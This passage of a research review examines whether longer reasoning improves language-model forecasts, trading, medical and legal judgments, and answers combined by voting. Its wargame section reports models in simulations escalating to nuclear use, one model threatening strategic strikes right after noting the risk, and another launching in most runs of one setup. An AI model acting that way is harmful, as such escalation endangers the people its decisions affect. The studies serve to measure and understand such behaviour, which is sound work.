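The term (p − q)² comes from the forecaster's error and is zero only when p = q, so an accurate probability scores best. The term q(1 − q) comes from chance, and no forecast can reduce it, so a low score may only mean that the questions were easy. If 5% of the events in a set happen, forecasting 5% for every event scores 0.0475. For this reason, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tested models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, compares their scores with base rates.

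### Forecasts that improve with effort

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news from late December 2025 to March 2026 to agents whose training data ended earlier. The agents forecast the answers to 330 questions, such as who would become Nepal's prime minister. On each simulated day, they could search the news published so far and revise their forecasts. They could name up to five outcomes per question and give each a probability.

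The study's Brier skill score is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors over the outcomes, so here higher is better. An agent that makes no forecast scores 0, and one that puts all the probability on a wrong answer scores −1. An agent that gave the eventual Super Bowl winner 55% and two other teams 25% and 10% would score 1 − 0.45² − 0.25² − 0.10² = 0.725.

GPT-5.5 became more accurate as its effort setting rose to "high", but not beyond that. Its Brier skill score showed a similar pattern and improved most between no reasoning and some. Without reasoning, the score was so far below zero that the model would have scored much higher by making no forecasts. Removing reasoning reduced accuracy less, which suggests that reasoning helped most with assigning probabilities to outcomes.

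At high effort GPT-5.5 also made many more searches and other tool calls, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of thinking from that of gathering evidence. Two further tests at the highest setting suggest that evidence mattered a great deal. When GPT-5.5 answered each question the day before it resolved, with no limit on searches, it was right 31.2% of the time. That was about twice its accuracy when it was given only the results of a single search.

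In the other test, Goel and colleagues added no news after the first day. Final accuracy was 17.9%, compared with 24.8% when new articles kept arriving. GPT-5.5 still revised its forecasts, grew more confident, and ended with a negative Brier skill score. Asking a model to reconsider the same documents repeatedly before a decision risks the same result.

Even with fresh news, GPT-5.5 was often too confident. When its final top answer was wrong, it had given that answer a probability of at least 50% in 27.4% of cases and at least 75% in 9.1%.

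### A procedure in place of effort

*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a fixed procedure can replace some of the reasoning. An ordinary search agent collects evidence, discusses it in prose and then states a probability. The paper's method, AuditForecast, makes the language model calculate a starting probability, usually from a simple statistical model, then convert it to odds and multiply the odds by a number for each further piece of evidence.

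One question was whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on May 19, 2026. The model started from a price of $296.71 and a typical daily movement of 1.53%, which gave a probability of 23.6%, or odds of 0.308. It multiplied the odds by 0.85 for weak stock index futures, by 0.78 because the price had repeatedly risen above $300 and fallen back, and by 1.12 for good earnings:

0.308 × 0.85 × 0.78 × 1.12 = 0.229.

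Converting the odds of 0.229 back to a probability gives 0.229/1.229, or about 19%. AuditForecast ran 12 searches. Three research agents that weighed the evidence in prose ran 21 to 33 searches each and put the probability at 75%, 45% and 43%. The shares closed below $300.

Cao and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 at low, medium and high effort on 90 Polymarket questions. The ordinary search agent did much worse at low effort. Forecasts made with AuditForecast stayed fairly stable across the settings, and at every setting they were better than the ordinary agent's forecasts and the probabilities implied by market prices. In a larger test on 562 Polymarket questions at medium effort, AuditForecast lowered GPT-5.4's Brier score from 0.134 to 0.123. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.127 with AuditForecast, better than the larger model without it.

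These questions suit the method unusually well. In the larger test, 369 of the 562 were about whether something such as a share price would pass a threshold, and standard formulas can estimate the chance of that. The results are also not fully independent, because one market movement can settle many such questions at once.

Just telling a model to reason in this way can make its forecasts worse. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tried 38 prompts on four older models without reasoning training or search. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the Brier score (where lower is better) by 0.011, which could be due to chance. Asking for Bayesian reasoning raised it by 0.030, a clearly worse result. The Bayesian prompt also produced the most extreme forecasts, which were on average 20 percentage points from 50%,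 compared with 13 for the plain prompt. In AuditForecast, the model looks up the inputs and runs code to do the arithmetic, which may explain the different results, though its newer models may also be part of the reason.

### Estimates without useful evidence

Hobor and colleagues tested how reasoning effort affects estimates made from memory, though they asked about population statistics rather than future events. Across nine reasoning models, error size showed no overall trend with effort. The table gives the median error as a percentage of the true value.

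| Model | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.6 | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.9 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.6 | 39.0 | 37.3 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 5.9 | 25.7 | 24.2 |

Choosing Opus over Haiku made far more difference than changing the effort level, as it did for the ranges these models gave. GPT-5.2 improved a lot from low to medium effort and little after that. The extra effort only brought it level with GPT-4.1, an older model with no reasoning mode, which had an error of 38.7%.

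DeepSeek-Reasoner seems to get worse with more effort only because it answered so few questions at low effort. On 88.8% of questions, it used up its 2,000-token budget before giving an answer, and the questions it did answer were probably easier.

Searching the web didn't help here. In a small test at low effort, estimates with search were better than those without it only 39.8% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error more than doubled. The correct answers were figures that Hobor and colleagues had calculated from raw data and that appeared in no published source, so a search could find only related numbers, which may have misled the models. In *FutureSim*, by contrast, new articles were often directly relevant to the answer.

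### A year of simulated trading

Chen and Wang (2026), in *The Price of Thought*, tested whether reasoning improves investment returns. On each of 241 trading days in 2024, a model scored the same 100 large US stocks on their expected performance over the next five trading days. A fixed trading strategy bought the ten stocks with the highest scores and sold short the ten with the lowest (a short sale profits when the price falls). The strategy held each position for five trading days and paid 0.1% per trade.

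The models were DeepSeek-Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each received numerical data such as past returns, news articles, or the same articles with names and dates removed to make it harder to recall what had happened. The prompt and trading rule stayed the same, and only the effort setting changed. The table shows how many basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) low reasoning effort added to the daily return compared with no reasoning, or with minimal reasoning for Gemini, which can't switch it off entirely. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

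| Model | Numerical data | News | Masked news |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash | +6.2 (−7.2 to +19.6) | +0.4 (−9.0 to +9.8) | +1.4 (−6.8 to +9.7) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +3.5 (−2.5 to +9.6) | −0.6 (−5.9 to +4.7) | 0.0 (−4.3 to +4.4) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +0.8 (−6.2 to +7.7) | −0.1 (−8.1 to +7.8) | −1.1 (−8.4 to +6.2) |

Chen and Wang decided in advance that a gain of 0.25 basis points a day, or about 0.6% of the invested capital over a year, would be worthwhile. None of the nine comparisons established or ruled out a gain of that size. For an 80% chance of detection, the true gain had to be at least 6.2 basis points a day (roughly 16% a year) in the most precise comparison and 19.2 (roughly 48% a year) in the least precise. Precision grows with the square root of the number of days, so even the most precise comparison would need (6.2/0.25)² ≈ 615 times as much data, or nearly 600 years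 of trading, to have the same chance of detecting a gain of 0.25 basis points a day.

The results also depended heavily on the period. With numerical data, low effort lowered DeepSeek's daily return by 10.0 basis points in the first half of 2024 and raised it by 20.7 in the second. Testing only one half could therefore have misled an investor.

Chen and Wang found a clear loss in only one comparison. On 48 of the dates, they ran each comparison three times to see whether the results depended on the randomness of the model's output. With masked news, low effort lowered DeepSeek's return in all three runs, by an average of 9.0 basis points a day (interval −16.2 to −1.8). Repeating the runs makes a fluke in the model's output unlikely, but it adds no new market days. The loss may be specific to those 48 dates, since one of the three runs was the original, which showed a small gain over the whole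 year. The interval corresponds to a p-value of about 0.015, but a simple correction for the nine comparisons repeated this way raises that to about 0.13.

DeepSeek also ran at higher settings on these dates. At maximum effort, it did worse than with no reasoning for all three kinds of input, by 4.1 to 8.2 basis points a day, though each difference could be due to chance.

The experiment hardly tested reasoning for GPT-5.6 Luna. Its reported reasoning was at most about 92 tokens per low-effort request, and each request covered 25 stocks. DeepSeek averaged about 22,000 tokens per request across its three reasoning levels.

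Chen and Wang recommend the lowest reasoning level as the default because more reasoning is certain to cost more but may not help. However, low effort added only 38 cents to GPT's bill for the whole year of numerical data, while a gain of 0.25 basis points a day on $1 million would be worth about $6,300 a year.

In an earlier comparison, Sodha (2025) found in *When Reasoning Fails* that GPT-5 with 512 reasoning tokens had no net advantage over GPT-4o mini in ranking Indian stocks. This is weaker evidence because the two models differ in much more than reasoning.

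### Strategies written with and without feedback

In *Quant-Arena*, Qian, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including some of the strongest available, to write programs that pick Chinese stocks. In one version of the task, a model could test up to five drafts on data from 2022 and 2023 before committing to one. In the other, it had to commit without seeing any results. The researchers then ran each program on data from 2024, which the models had not seen.

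With feedback, six of the nine models got their best overall score below their highest effort setting. This is weak evidence against more thinking, because we would expect between six and seven to do so by chance if effort made no difference. That expected count is the sum of each model's chance of doing best at a lower setting, which is four in five for a model with five settings.

Comparing each model's lowest and highest settings is more informative. The table gives the average return in 2024 across the nine models.

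| Feedback before committing | Lowest effort | Highest effort | Models that did better at highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to five tests | −8.9% | −5.8% | 6 of 9 |
| None | −8.5% | −16.2% | 3 of 9 |

More reasoning effort was associated with better returns when models could test their ideas, and with worse returns when they couldn't. This contrast is worrying because the version without feedback is closer to a one-shot decision. But the evidence is weak, because Qian and colleagues ran each setting only once, and GPT-5.6 Terra's return alone fell from +9.5% to −32.3%. Both differences could be due to chance.

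Feedback can make extra effort useful, as one success shows. After its drafts had lost money in both test years, GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest effort setting added a rule to hold cash whenever recent market returns were negative. Its program earned 10.7% in 2024, less than the market's 17.1%, but its value never fell more than 6.8% below an earlier peak. At low effort with feedback, Astra's program fell by 25.7%. At the second-highest setting without feedback, its program lost 16.7% over the year. Only one of the 38 programs written with feedback beat the market, and GPT-6 Sol wrote it at medium effort.

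### Why the two fields differ

The most obvious difference between the two studies is that models in *FutureSim* could look for and read more evidence when they thought for longer. *The Price of Thought* gave models the same information at every effort level, so those that thought for longer could only reinterpret it.

Investment is also noisier than political forecasting. A month's news often makes one answer to a political question much more likely, but most of a share's movement over a few days is unpredictable, so even a better ranking of stocks may not show up in returns for years.

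Competition also matters, because an investor profits only by knowing something the price doesn't already reflect. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens, the event's true probability is 80%, and the contract costs 80 cents. If more reasoning moves a model's estimate from 60% to 80%, its expected Brier score improves by 0.04. But the expected profit from buying or selling the contract is zero with either estimate, ignoring fees.

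Market prices aren't always that accurate. Cao and colleagues' method beat Polymarket's implied probabilities, and *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that some models did better than the market when an event was still some way off. Close to the event, market prices reflected breaking news faster than the models' forecasts did. Such gains are probably harder to achieve in large US stocks than in small prediction markets, and any profitable pattern tends to fade once enough traders use it.

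Model size probably explains less. *The Price of Thought* tested three small, low-cost models, and a stronger model might use its reasoning better. But Quant-Arena included much stronger models, and their returns didn't rise reliably with effort either.

How a system divides work between the model and other software may matter more than how long the model thinks. In *Agents Are Not Algorithms*, Cheng, Granger and colleagues (2026) found that a trading agent could compete with a fixed algorithm when the agent only judged which offers to accept, while other software did the calculations in advance and carried out the trades. AuditForecast also uses code for the arithmetic.

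### What many bets can tell someone making one

If higher reasoning effort improves forecasts on similar questions, it is worth using for a single decision too, though the average improvement can't show whether the model's 80% forecast is right in this case.

The forecasting tests also differ from one-shot decisions. Agents in *FutureSim* could revise their forecasts until the day before a question resolved, and the final scores reflect those revisions. A company that must sign a contract in January can't base that decision on information that only becomes available in March.

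The trading simulation spread its money over 20 positions a day and replaced them every five sessions, so a single mistake could not ruin the portfolio the way it could ruin someone who puts their savings into one company.

A single result is also almost no evidence of whether reasoning helped. If DeepSeek's true gain from reasoning with numerical data were 6.2 basis points a day, the largest estimate in the study, the difference in returns between the portfolios chosen with and without reasoning would typically vary by about 106 basis points from day to day. The portfolio chosen with reasoning would therefore do better on only about 52% of days.

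## What is known about medicine, law and military crises?

Doctors, lawyers and military commanders sometimes make choices they cannot undo, so evidence from their fields is relevant here. In medicine, longer reasoning raises models' scores on exam questions but stops helping once they lack the knowledge to answer. In law, the few comparisons have mixed results. In simulated military crises, changing what a model thinks about has greatly changed its decisions, but the best-known experiment did not vary how long the model thinks.

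### Thinking budgets on medical exams

Bi, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the most extensive medical test, reported in *Exploring Efficiency Frontiers of Thinking Budget in Medical Reasoning*. They tested two families of open models, Qwen3 (1.7 to 235 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-R1 (1.5 to 70 billion), on 15 sets of 200 multiple-choice questions on specialties such as neurology and kidney disease. They set thinking budgets from zero to 1,024 tokens and also ran the models with no limit. Thinking improved accuracy by 15–20% for the smaller models and 5–10% for the larger ones. Most of the gain came in the first 256 tokens, and little came after 512.

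Bi and colleagues fit these results with a formula. If T is the budget in tokens and M is the model's size in billions of parameters, then

accuracy = 0.08 ln(T + 1) + 0.12 ln(M) + γ,

where ln is the natural logarithm and γ depends on how hard the questions are. Doubling the budget adds 0.08 × ln 2 ≈ 0.055, or about 5.5 percentage points. That would be a strong argument for maximum thinking on an important case, but the formula doesn't match the measurements. Going from zero to 1,024 tokens amounts to ten doublings, which should add 55 points, and the measured gains were at most about 20. To match gains of 5 to 20 points, a doubling would have to add only 0.5 to 2 points on average, and less than that beyond 512 tokens. The term for model size is too steep as well. It predicts a gap of 59 points between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models, which scored 45% and 62.5% on one set of hard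 cardiovascular questions.

Some of the measured gain may also come from interrupting the models. Qwen3 accepts a budget directly, but for DeepSeek-R1 the experimenters generated a full reasoning trace and cut it off at the limit. Wu found the same problem in earlier experiments on reasoning length.

One of their cases shows both the benefit and the problem of longer thinking. A 39-year-old woman has worsening nerve damage and high blood sugar, which suggests diabetes, but her symptoms began six months before doctors found the high blood sugar. The correct cause is an abnormal antibody protein. With unlimited thinking, the largest Qwen3 model went over the same evidence for more than 2,000 words before it used the timeline to rule out diabetes. Three of the five smaller Qwen3 models named the protein as the sole cause only when their thinking was unlimited. But the largest model also chose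 it with no thinking, then listed four possible causes at 256 tokens and three at 512.

### Where the medical gains stop

In *m1*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on medical questions with worked reasoning, then measured accuracy at increasingly long reasoning budgets. Accuracy stopped improving at about 4,000 tokens. In the abstract, they warn that accuracy may fall beyond that point because of overthinking, but in the results section they report only that the improvements level off. The training data may partly explain the plateau, because most of the worked examples had about 1,000 tokens of reasoning and few had more than 3,000, so the models had little training on longer reasoning.

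Huang and colleagues blame missing and mistaken medical knowledge. One question depended on the fact that the anterior ethmoidal artery belongs to the internal carotid system. A 7-billion-parameter model that lacked this fact wrote the longest trace and got the answer wrong, while two models that had it needed only brief reasoning. Appending "Wait" to make a model keep reasoning barely changed accuracy and sometimes did harm. In a question about a girl with fused kidneys, the model first gave the right answer, but when forced to continue, it misstated the anatomy and switched to a wrong answer.

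Using a larger model helped much more. After training on the same 1,000 examples, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 57.8% across the question sets and the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 68.2%. This fits Zhao and colleagues' argument that reasoning cannot supply facts a model never learned. For a single hard case, switching to a model with more medical knowledge is probably a better use of money than letting a small model reason for longer.

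### What exam questions leave out

The question about nerve damage came with the results of glucose, antibody, spinal fluid and toxicology tests. In a clinic, a doctor has to decide whether to order each test and whether to start treatment before the results arrive. The exam question leaves out those decisions, and its only options are diagnoses.

Suppose a patient has a 70% chance of a condition that surgery would cure. Operating gains 10 if the patient has the condition and loses 20 if not, so operating now is worth

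0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.

If a further test would settle the diagnosis, and waiting for it does 1 unit of harm, testing first is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. An exam gives full marks for naming the most likely condition, whether or not the model would have recommended operating immediately. Extra reasoning that makes a model more confident in the diagnosis could leave the patient worse off if the doctor skips the test as a result.

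Some newer studies use tasks closer to clinical work. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), models read a simulated patient's symptoms and vital signs, judge how severe the case is and assign an emergency triage level. The study measures how cautious each model is once it has judged the danger, not whether longer thinking improves triage. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (2026) measures how accurately models estimate the severity of post-traumatic stress disorder. A doctor would use such an estimate in choosing a treatment, but the study doesn't test that choice.

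### Contract clauses and court cases

In law, the clearest evidence against longer reasoning comes from *When Reasoning Becomes Overthinking* (Wardas, 2026), which tested how well models judge whether clauses in German employment contracts are lawful. Wardas varied reasoning effort and compared models, using a dataset that Wardas and Matthes (2025) had extended with examination guidelines and legal sources in *LLMs for Legal Subsumption in German Employment Contracts*. More reasoning effort made the classifications worse. GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning mode, had the highest macro F1 score, 0.60, ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wardas found that the reasoning models understood the law and followed the instructions but read ambiguous terms too critically.

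The effort comparison is the more useful of the two, since GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 differ in much more than reasoning. But a lower F1 score doesn't always mean worse decisions. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged clauses that really are unlawful, with recall, the share of unlawful clauses that the model flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each category, here lawful and unlawful. For example, a contract might have 20 unlawful clauses and 80 lawful ones, and longer reasoning might make a model more likely to label a clause unlawful.

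| | Brief reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful clauses flagged | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Lawful clauses flagged | 8 of 80 | 24 of 80 |
| Macro F1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Total loss | 88 | 64 |

The last row assigns a loss of 10 to missing an unlawful clause and a loss of 1 to a false alarm, which means a lawyer has to take a second look. With these weights, longer reasoning lowers the loss even though it lowers macro F1. If the two errors counted equally, longer reasoning would raise the loss from 16 to 28. An employer can't tell from macro F1 alone which of these situations applies.

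Comparisons of models with and without thinking show mixed results. In *ContractEval* (2025), which asks models to find risky passages in commercial contracts, thinking increased the overlap between the text Qwen3 models extracted and the correct passage, but it lowered F1 for the models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of German legal reasoning, the thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 67.3 out of 100 on 531 questions about legal principles, and the version without thinking scored 63.3. On about 30 questions that called for longer answers, the thinking version passed 18% (five answers) and the other version passed 10% (three answers).

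In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), reasoning models scored 100% when they had to spot surface differences between court cases, but only 11–34% when they had to find every significant difference. The drop comes from changing the task, so it doesn't show what extra reasoning does on any one task and isn't further evidence against long reasoning.

None of these tests poses an irreversible choice. A lawyer can correct a contract review until the client signs, but signing, settling or letting a deadline pass binds the client. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) comes closer to real consequences by asking GPT-5.4 to forecast 30 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, but it varies the amount of context rather than the amount of reasoning. Predicting a judgment also differs from deciding whether to bring the case.

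### Nuclear crises in simulation

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The models saw only verbal descriptions of these options, without numbers or a ranking. Before acting, each model had to assess the situation, forecast its opponent's move and choose a public signal, which could differ from its move. Over 329 turns, the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning.

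Each model played 14 sides, 12 against the other models and two against itself. The table shows how often it crossed each threshold.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

(Tactical nuclear weapons are those for use on the battlefield. GPT-5.2 reached strategic war twice, both times because the simulation's random accidents raised its chosen action to a higher level.)

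Both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts, in 95% of games, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*. Commentators sometimes report this figure as the share of games in which the models used nuclear weapons. But Payne says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that tactical nuclear weapons were used in almost all games. This is compatible with the lower rates in the table, because a game counts if either side uses the weapons.

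Payne varied the scenario and the deadline but not reasoning effort. Every model had to reflect and forecast before every move, so the study shows that models escalated after elaborate reasoning, but not that the reasoning caused the escalation. The deadline seems to have mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, although the scenarios also differed in other ways. Models did not always show restraint after recognizing a danger. On one turn, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, then escalated by threatening strategic strikes.

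The escalation may also come from the design of the game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a wargame in which AI players twice found ways to avoid war. The players used nuclear weapons only after the designers gave one side the explicit objective of resolving a border dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times and, unlike Payne, let players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so they can't tell which difference between the two games mattered.

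### Changing what the model thinks about

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, asked a small Mistral model to write up to 250 words of private thoughts before acting in a 14-day wargame. The average escalation score fell from 6.37 to 4.61 when the model was told to balance objectives against the risk of provoking an adversary, and to 2.76 when it was told to think about de-escalation. Both instructions had the same word limit, so the topic made a large difference. Elbaum and Panter note that this exercise differs from the built-in thinking of reasoning models.

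Written reasoning can also keep a model committed to an earlier course of action. In *To Nuke or Not to Nuke*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) replayed 130 tense moments from the strategy game *Civilization V* with 13 models. At each moment, a model set its willingness to use nuclear weapons from 0 to 100. Deleting the written justifications for earlier moves lowered this setting by about 7 points on average, even though a different model had often written them. Someone who returns to a model for a final recommendation could try giving it the facts without its earlier arguments.

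The closest test to a one-shot decision is Touchent (2026), *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*. A model advises the only country with nuclear weapons on the last move of a game whose first nine rounds are fixed. Launching guarantees victory with no risk of retaliation. Touchent set the reasoning models to low effort throughout. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of 30 runs. Adding an instruction to think and write out all its analysis in English raised this to 93%. When the instruction specified Japanese instead, the rate was 37%, though the rest of the prompt was in English.

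The Japanese version left the launch rate almost unchanged, so the requirement to write everything out can't explain the rise by itself. The difference between 93% and 37% suggests that the reasoning helps determine the decision, though the instruction could also have changed how likely the model was to launch before it began to reason. Whether the English reasoning made the decision worse depends on the values of the person judging it. The prompt includes an instruction to win and doesn't mention victims, so someone who cares only about winning would approve of a launch.

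*Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (2026) compared models with thinking on and off, but it tested how they talk to users about conflicts, not what they would do in command. Thinking cut Claude Sonnet 4's failure rate from 17% to 8% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 26% to 20%. GPT-5.4-mini's went from 6% to 9%, which the paper describes as no meaningful change. When users pressed for a false equivalence between the two sides, DeepSeek-V3.2 failed 80% of the time with thinking and 87% without it.

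A single recommendation may also depend on chance. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put each prompt in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* to eight models five times. On prompts about whether to escalate a crisis, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. The researchers shuffled the options on every run, so the order may explain part of this disagreement. The scenarios have no correct answers, so even perfect agreement would not show that a recommendation was sound.

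### Testing one final choice

Researchers regularly describe these fields as high-stakes. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), an early wargame study, uses the term for military and foreign-policy decisions, and Bi and colleagues use it for medical settings. But a test in a high-stakes field may require a much less final decision. Bi and colleagues varied the thinking budget from zero to unlimited, but their models chose answers from a list. Touchent asked for one final decision but kept reasoning effort low.

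Experimenters could combine the two designs by running a decision like Touchent's at every effort level and stating in the prompt the values that should guide it. They would need more runs. Thirty runs per setting give an 80% chance of detecting a change in the launch rate only if the change is at least about 35 percentage points. Having the same chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% takes nearly 400 runs per setting. In medicine, a similar test could ask the model to choose between treating, testing further and waiting. Records of patients whose condition later became clear could help score the choices, provided the model sees only what the doctors knew at the time.

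## Is one long deliberation better than several separate ones?

In Touchent's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched nuclear weapons in 40% of identical runs and held back in the rest, so anyone who asked it only once would have got one answer or the other by chance. This spread matters more in a single decision, where the whole outcome can depend on which run the user got, than over thousands, where lucky and unlucky runs largely balance out. But the accounts clerk, who can pay the supplier only once, can ask a model five times first and discard any of the answers.

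### Random errors and repeated errors

Statisticians split a model's average squared error on a question into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right probability that the supplier's bank details are genuine is 0.80. Model A gives 0.95 every time, so its squared error is always 0.15² = 0.0225, all from bias. Model B gives 0.65 in half its runs and 0.95 in the other half, so its average squared error is also 0.0225, but all from variance. Averaging many of model B's answers brings the clerk close to 0.80, while averaging model A's still gives 0.95.

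*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured what share of models' errors comes from variance rather than bias. On a multiple-choice question, bias means favouring one particular wrong option, and variance means switching between options. The study sampled at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models, on tasks that included science questions and software repair.

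Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers split the runs on each question at the median length and compared the two groups. Errors were much more scattered in the longer runs, although accuracy was about the same. This comparison rules out differences between questions as the cause, but a run may still be long because the reasoning was already confused.

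Deliberately raising the reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy, and the share of error due to variance fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This evidence gives users no reason to expect more erratic answers from a higher effort setting.

A high variance share is also not bad in itself. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, and we score a right answer 1 and a wrong one 0, bias² is (1 − p)² and variance is p(1 − p). They add up to 1 − p, so the share due to variance is p. A high share therefore means that the model's errors are on questions it often gets right, and repeated runs can correct those errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias stayed the same. They point out that averaging is impractical for actions in the world, because people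 usually can't reset the situation and try again. Anyone making a one-shot decision therefore has to average the answers before acting.

### Forcing one trace to continue

*Does Thinking More always Help?* compares one long trace with several separate ones. The experimenters used the word "Wait" to force three small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output to keep reasoning about three sets of math problems. On the school problems in GSM8K, the smallest model normally used 385 tokens and got 82.2% right. Its accuracy rose to 87.3% at an average of 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980, a drop that selection can't explain.

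The paper explains the rise and fall with a model of variance. Imagine an archer whose aim is off to one side. If the archer's hand is perfectly steady, every arrow misses. A slight wobble lets some arrows hit the target, but a violent one scatters them everywhere. In the paper's version, the answers follow a bell curve with variance σ², the reward follows another with variance s², and their centres are a distance D apart. The expected reward is

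exp[−D² / 2(σ² + s²)] / √[2π(σ² + s²)].

As σ grows, the exponential term rises because more answers land near the target, but the square root in the denominator also grows because the answers spread more thinly. The reward peaks when σ² + s² = D². With D = 3 and s = 1, the reward is 0.030 at σ = 1, 0.081 at the best value of about 2.8, and 0.038 at σ = 10. If D is smaller than s, the aim was already good, and any extra spread lowers the reward.

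The early gain from "Wait" probably came from better reasoning, although on this account the answers only became more varied. For accuracy on GSM8K to rise from 82.2% to 87.3%, the smallest model had to correct more than a quarter of its wrong answers. GSM8K gives no credit for near misses, and random scatter would rarely hit the exact number. The account does fit the later decline, since the entropy of the model's answers, a measure of their spread, rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as its traces grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens.

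The experimenters then used the same number of tokens for separate traces and took the most common answer. With 16,000 tokens on GSM8K, voting raised the smallest model's accuracy by 10.1 points over a single ordinary trace, whereas forced continuation lowered it by 11.8, a difference of about 22 points. At 385 tokens per ordinary trace, this compares about 40 votes with one trace forced to run to about 40 times its natural length. The result is strong evidence against forcing a model to continue, but not much evidence about higher effort settings.

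### What voting can correct

If five independent answers are each right with probability p, the chance that at least three are right is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

If each of five independent answers has a p = 0.7 chance of being correct, the majority is correct with probability 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 83.7%. At p = 0.4, the probability is 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010 = 31.7%, lower than the 40% for a single answer. Voting reduces random error, but it makes an error more likely if the model already makes it more than half the time.

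When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win without a strict majority. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* calls this plurality voting. Suppose each of five answers has a 40% chance of being right, and no two wrong answers are the same. The right answer wins whenever it appears at least twice, which happens 66.3% of the time. If the wrong answers are all the same, the right answer wins only 31.7% of the time, as before. The clerk's choice between paying and refusing is an example of this second case, because there is only one way to be wrong.

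Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* switched thinking on and off in two Qwen3 models and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. Thinking raised this rate in all ten comparisons, for example from 30% to 49% for the larger model on MATH-500. But it also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of eight answers were right, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so voting among several answers was still useful. On problems the models still got wrong, asking several times was more likely to produce the same wrong answer each time.

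Errors are also correlated because every run uses the same model, prompt and documents. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on three-quarters of questions and 10% of the time on the rest. Its average accuracy is 70%, as in the first calculation, but a majority vote of five runs is right only 74.6% of the time instead of 83.7%. Even with unlimited votes, accuracy would reach only 75%, because the model usually gets the remaining quarter wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that, with enough votes, the error rate approaches the share of cases in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

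*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses a common formula for the number of independent votes that N correlated ones are worth:

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two votes. At ρ = 0.3, eight votes are worth 2.6, and no number of votes is worth more than 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3. The paper tried to lower ρ in a mathematics competition by giving each vote a different strategy, such as working backwards, but this didn't help. Switching to a stronger model made a difference of 8 points, while changes to the prompts made a difference of at most about 2.

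Polling different models doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

### How many votes should it take to act?

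A simple majority vote treats wrong approvals and wrong rejections as equally bad. Li and Hai (2026) analysed 174,384 yes-or-no votes by 28 models in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. Setting the number of approvals required according to how bad each error is, while treating the votes as independent, lowered the loss by 13% compared with a simple majority. Li and Hai also show that correlated errors can change the best number of approvals to require.

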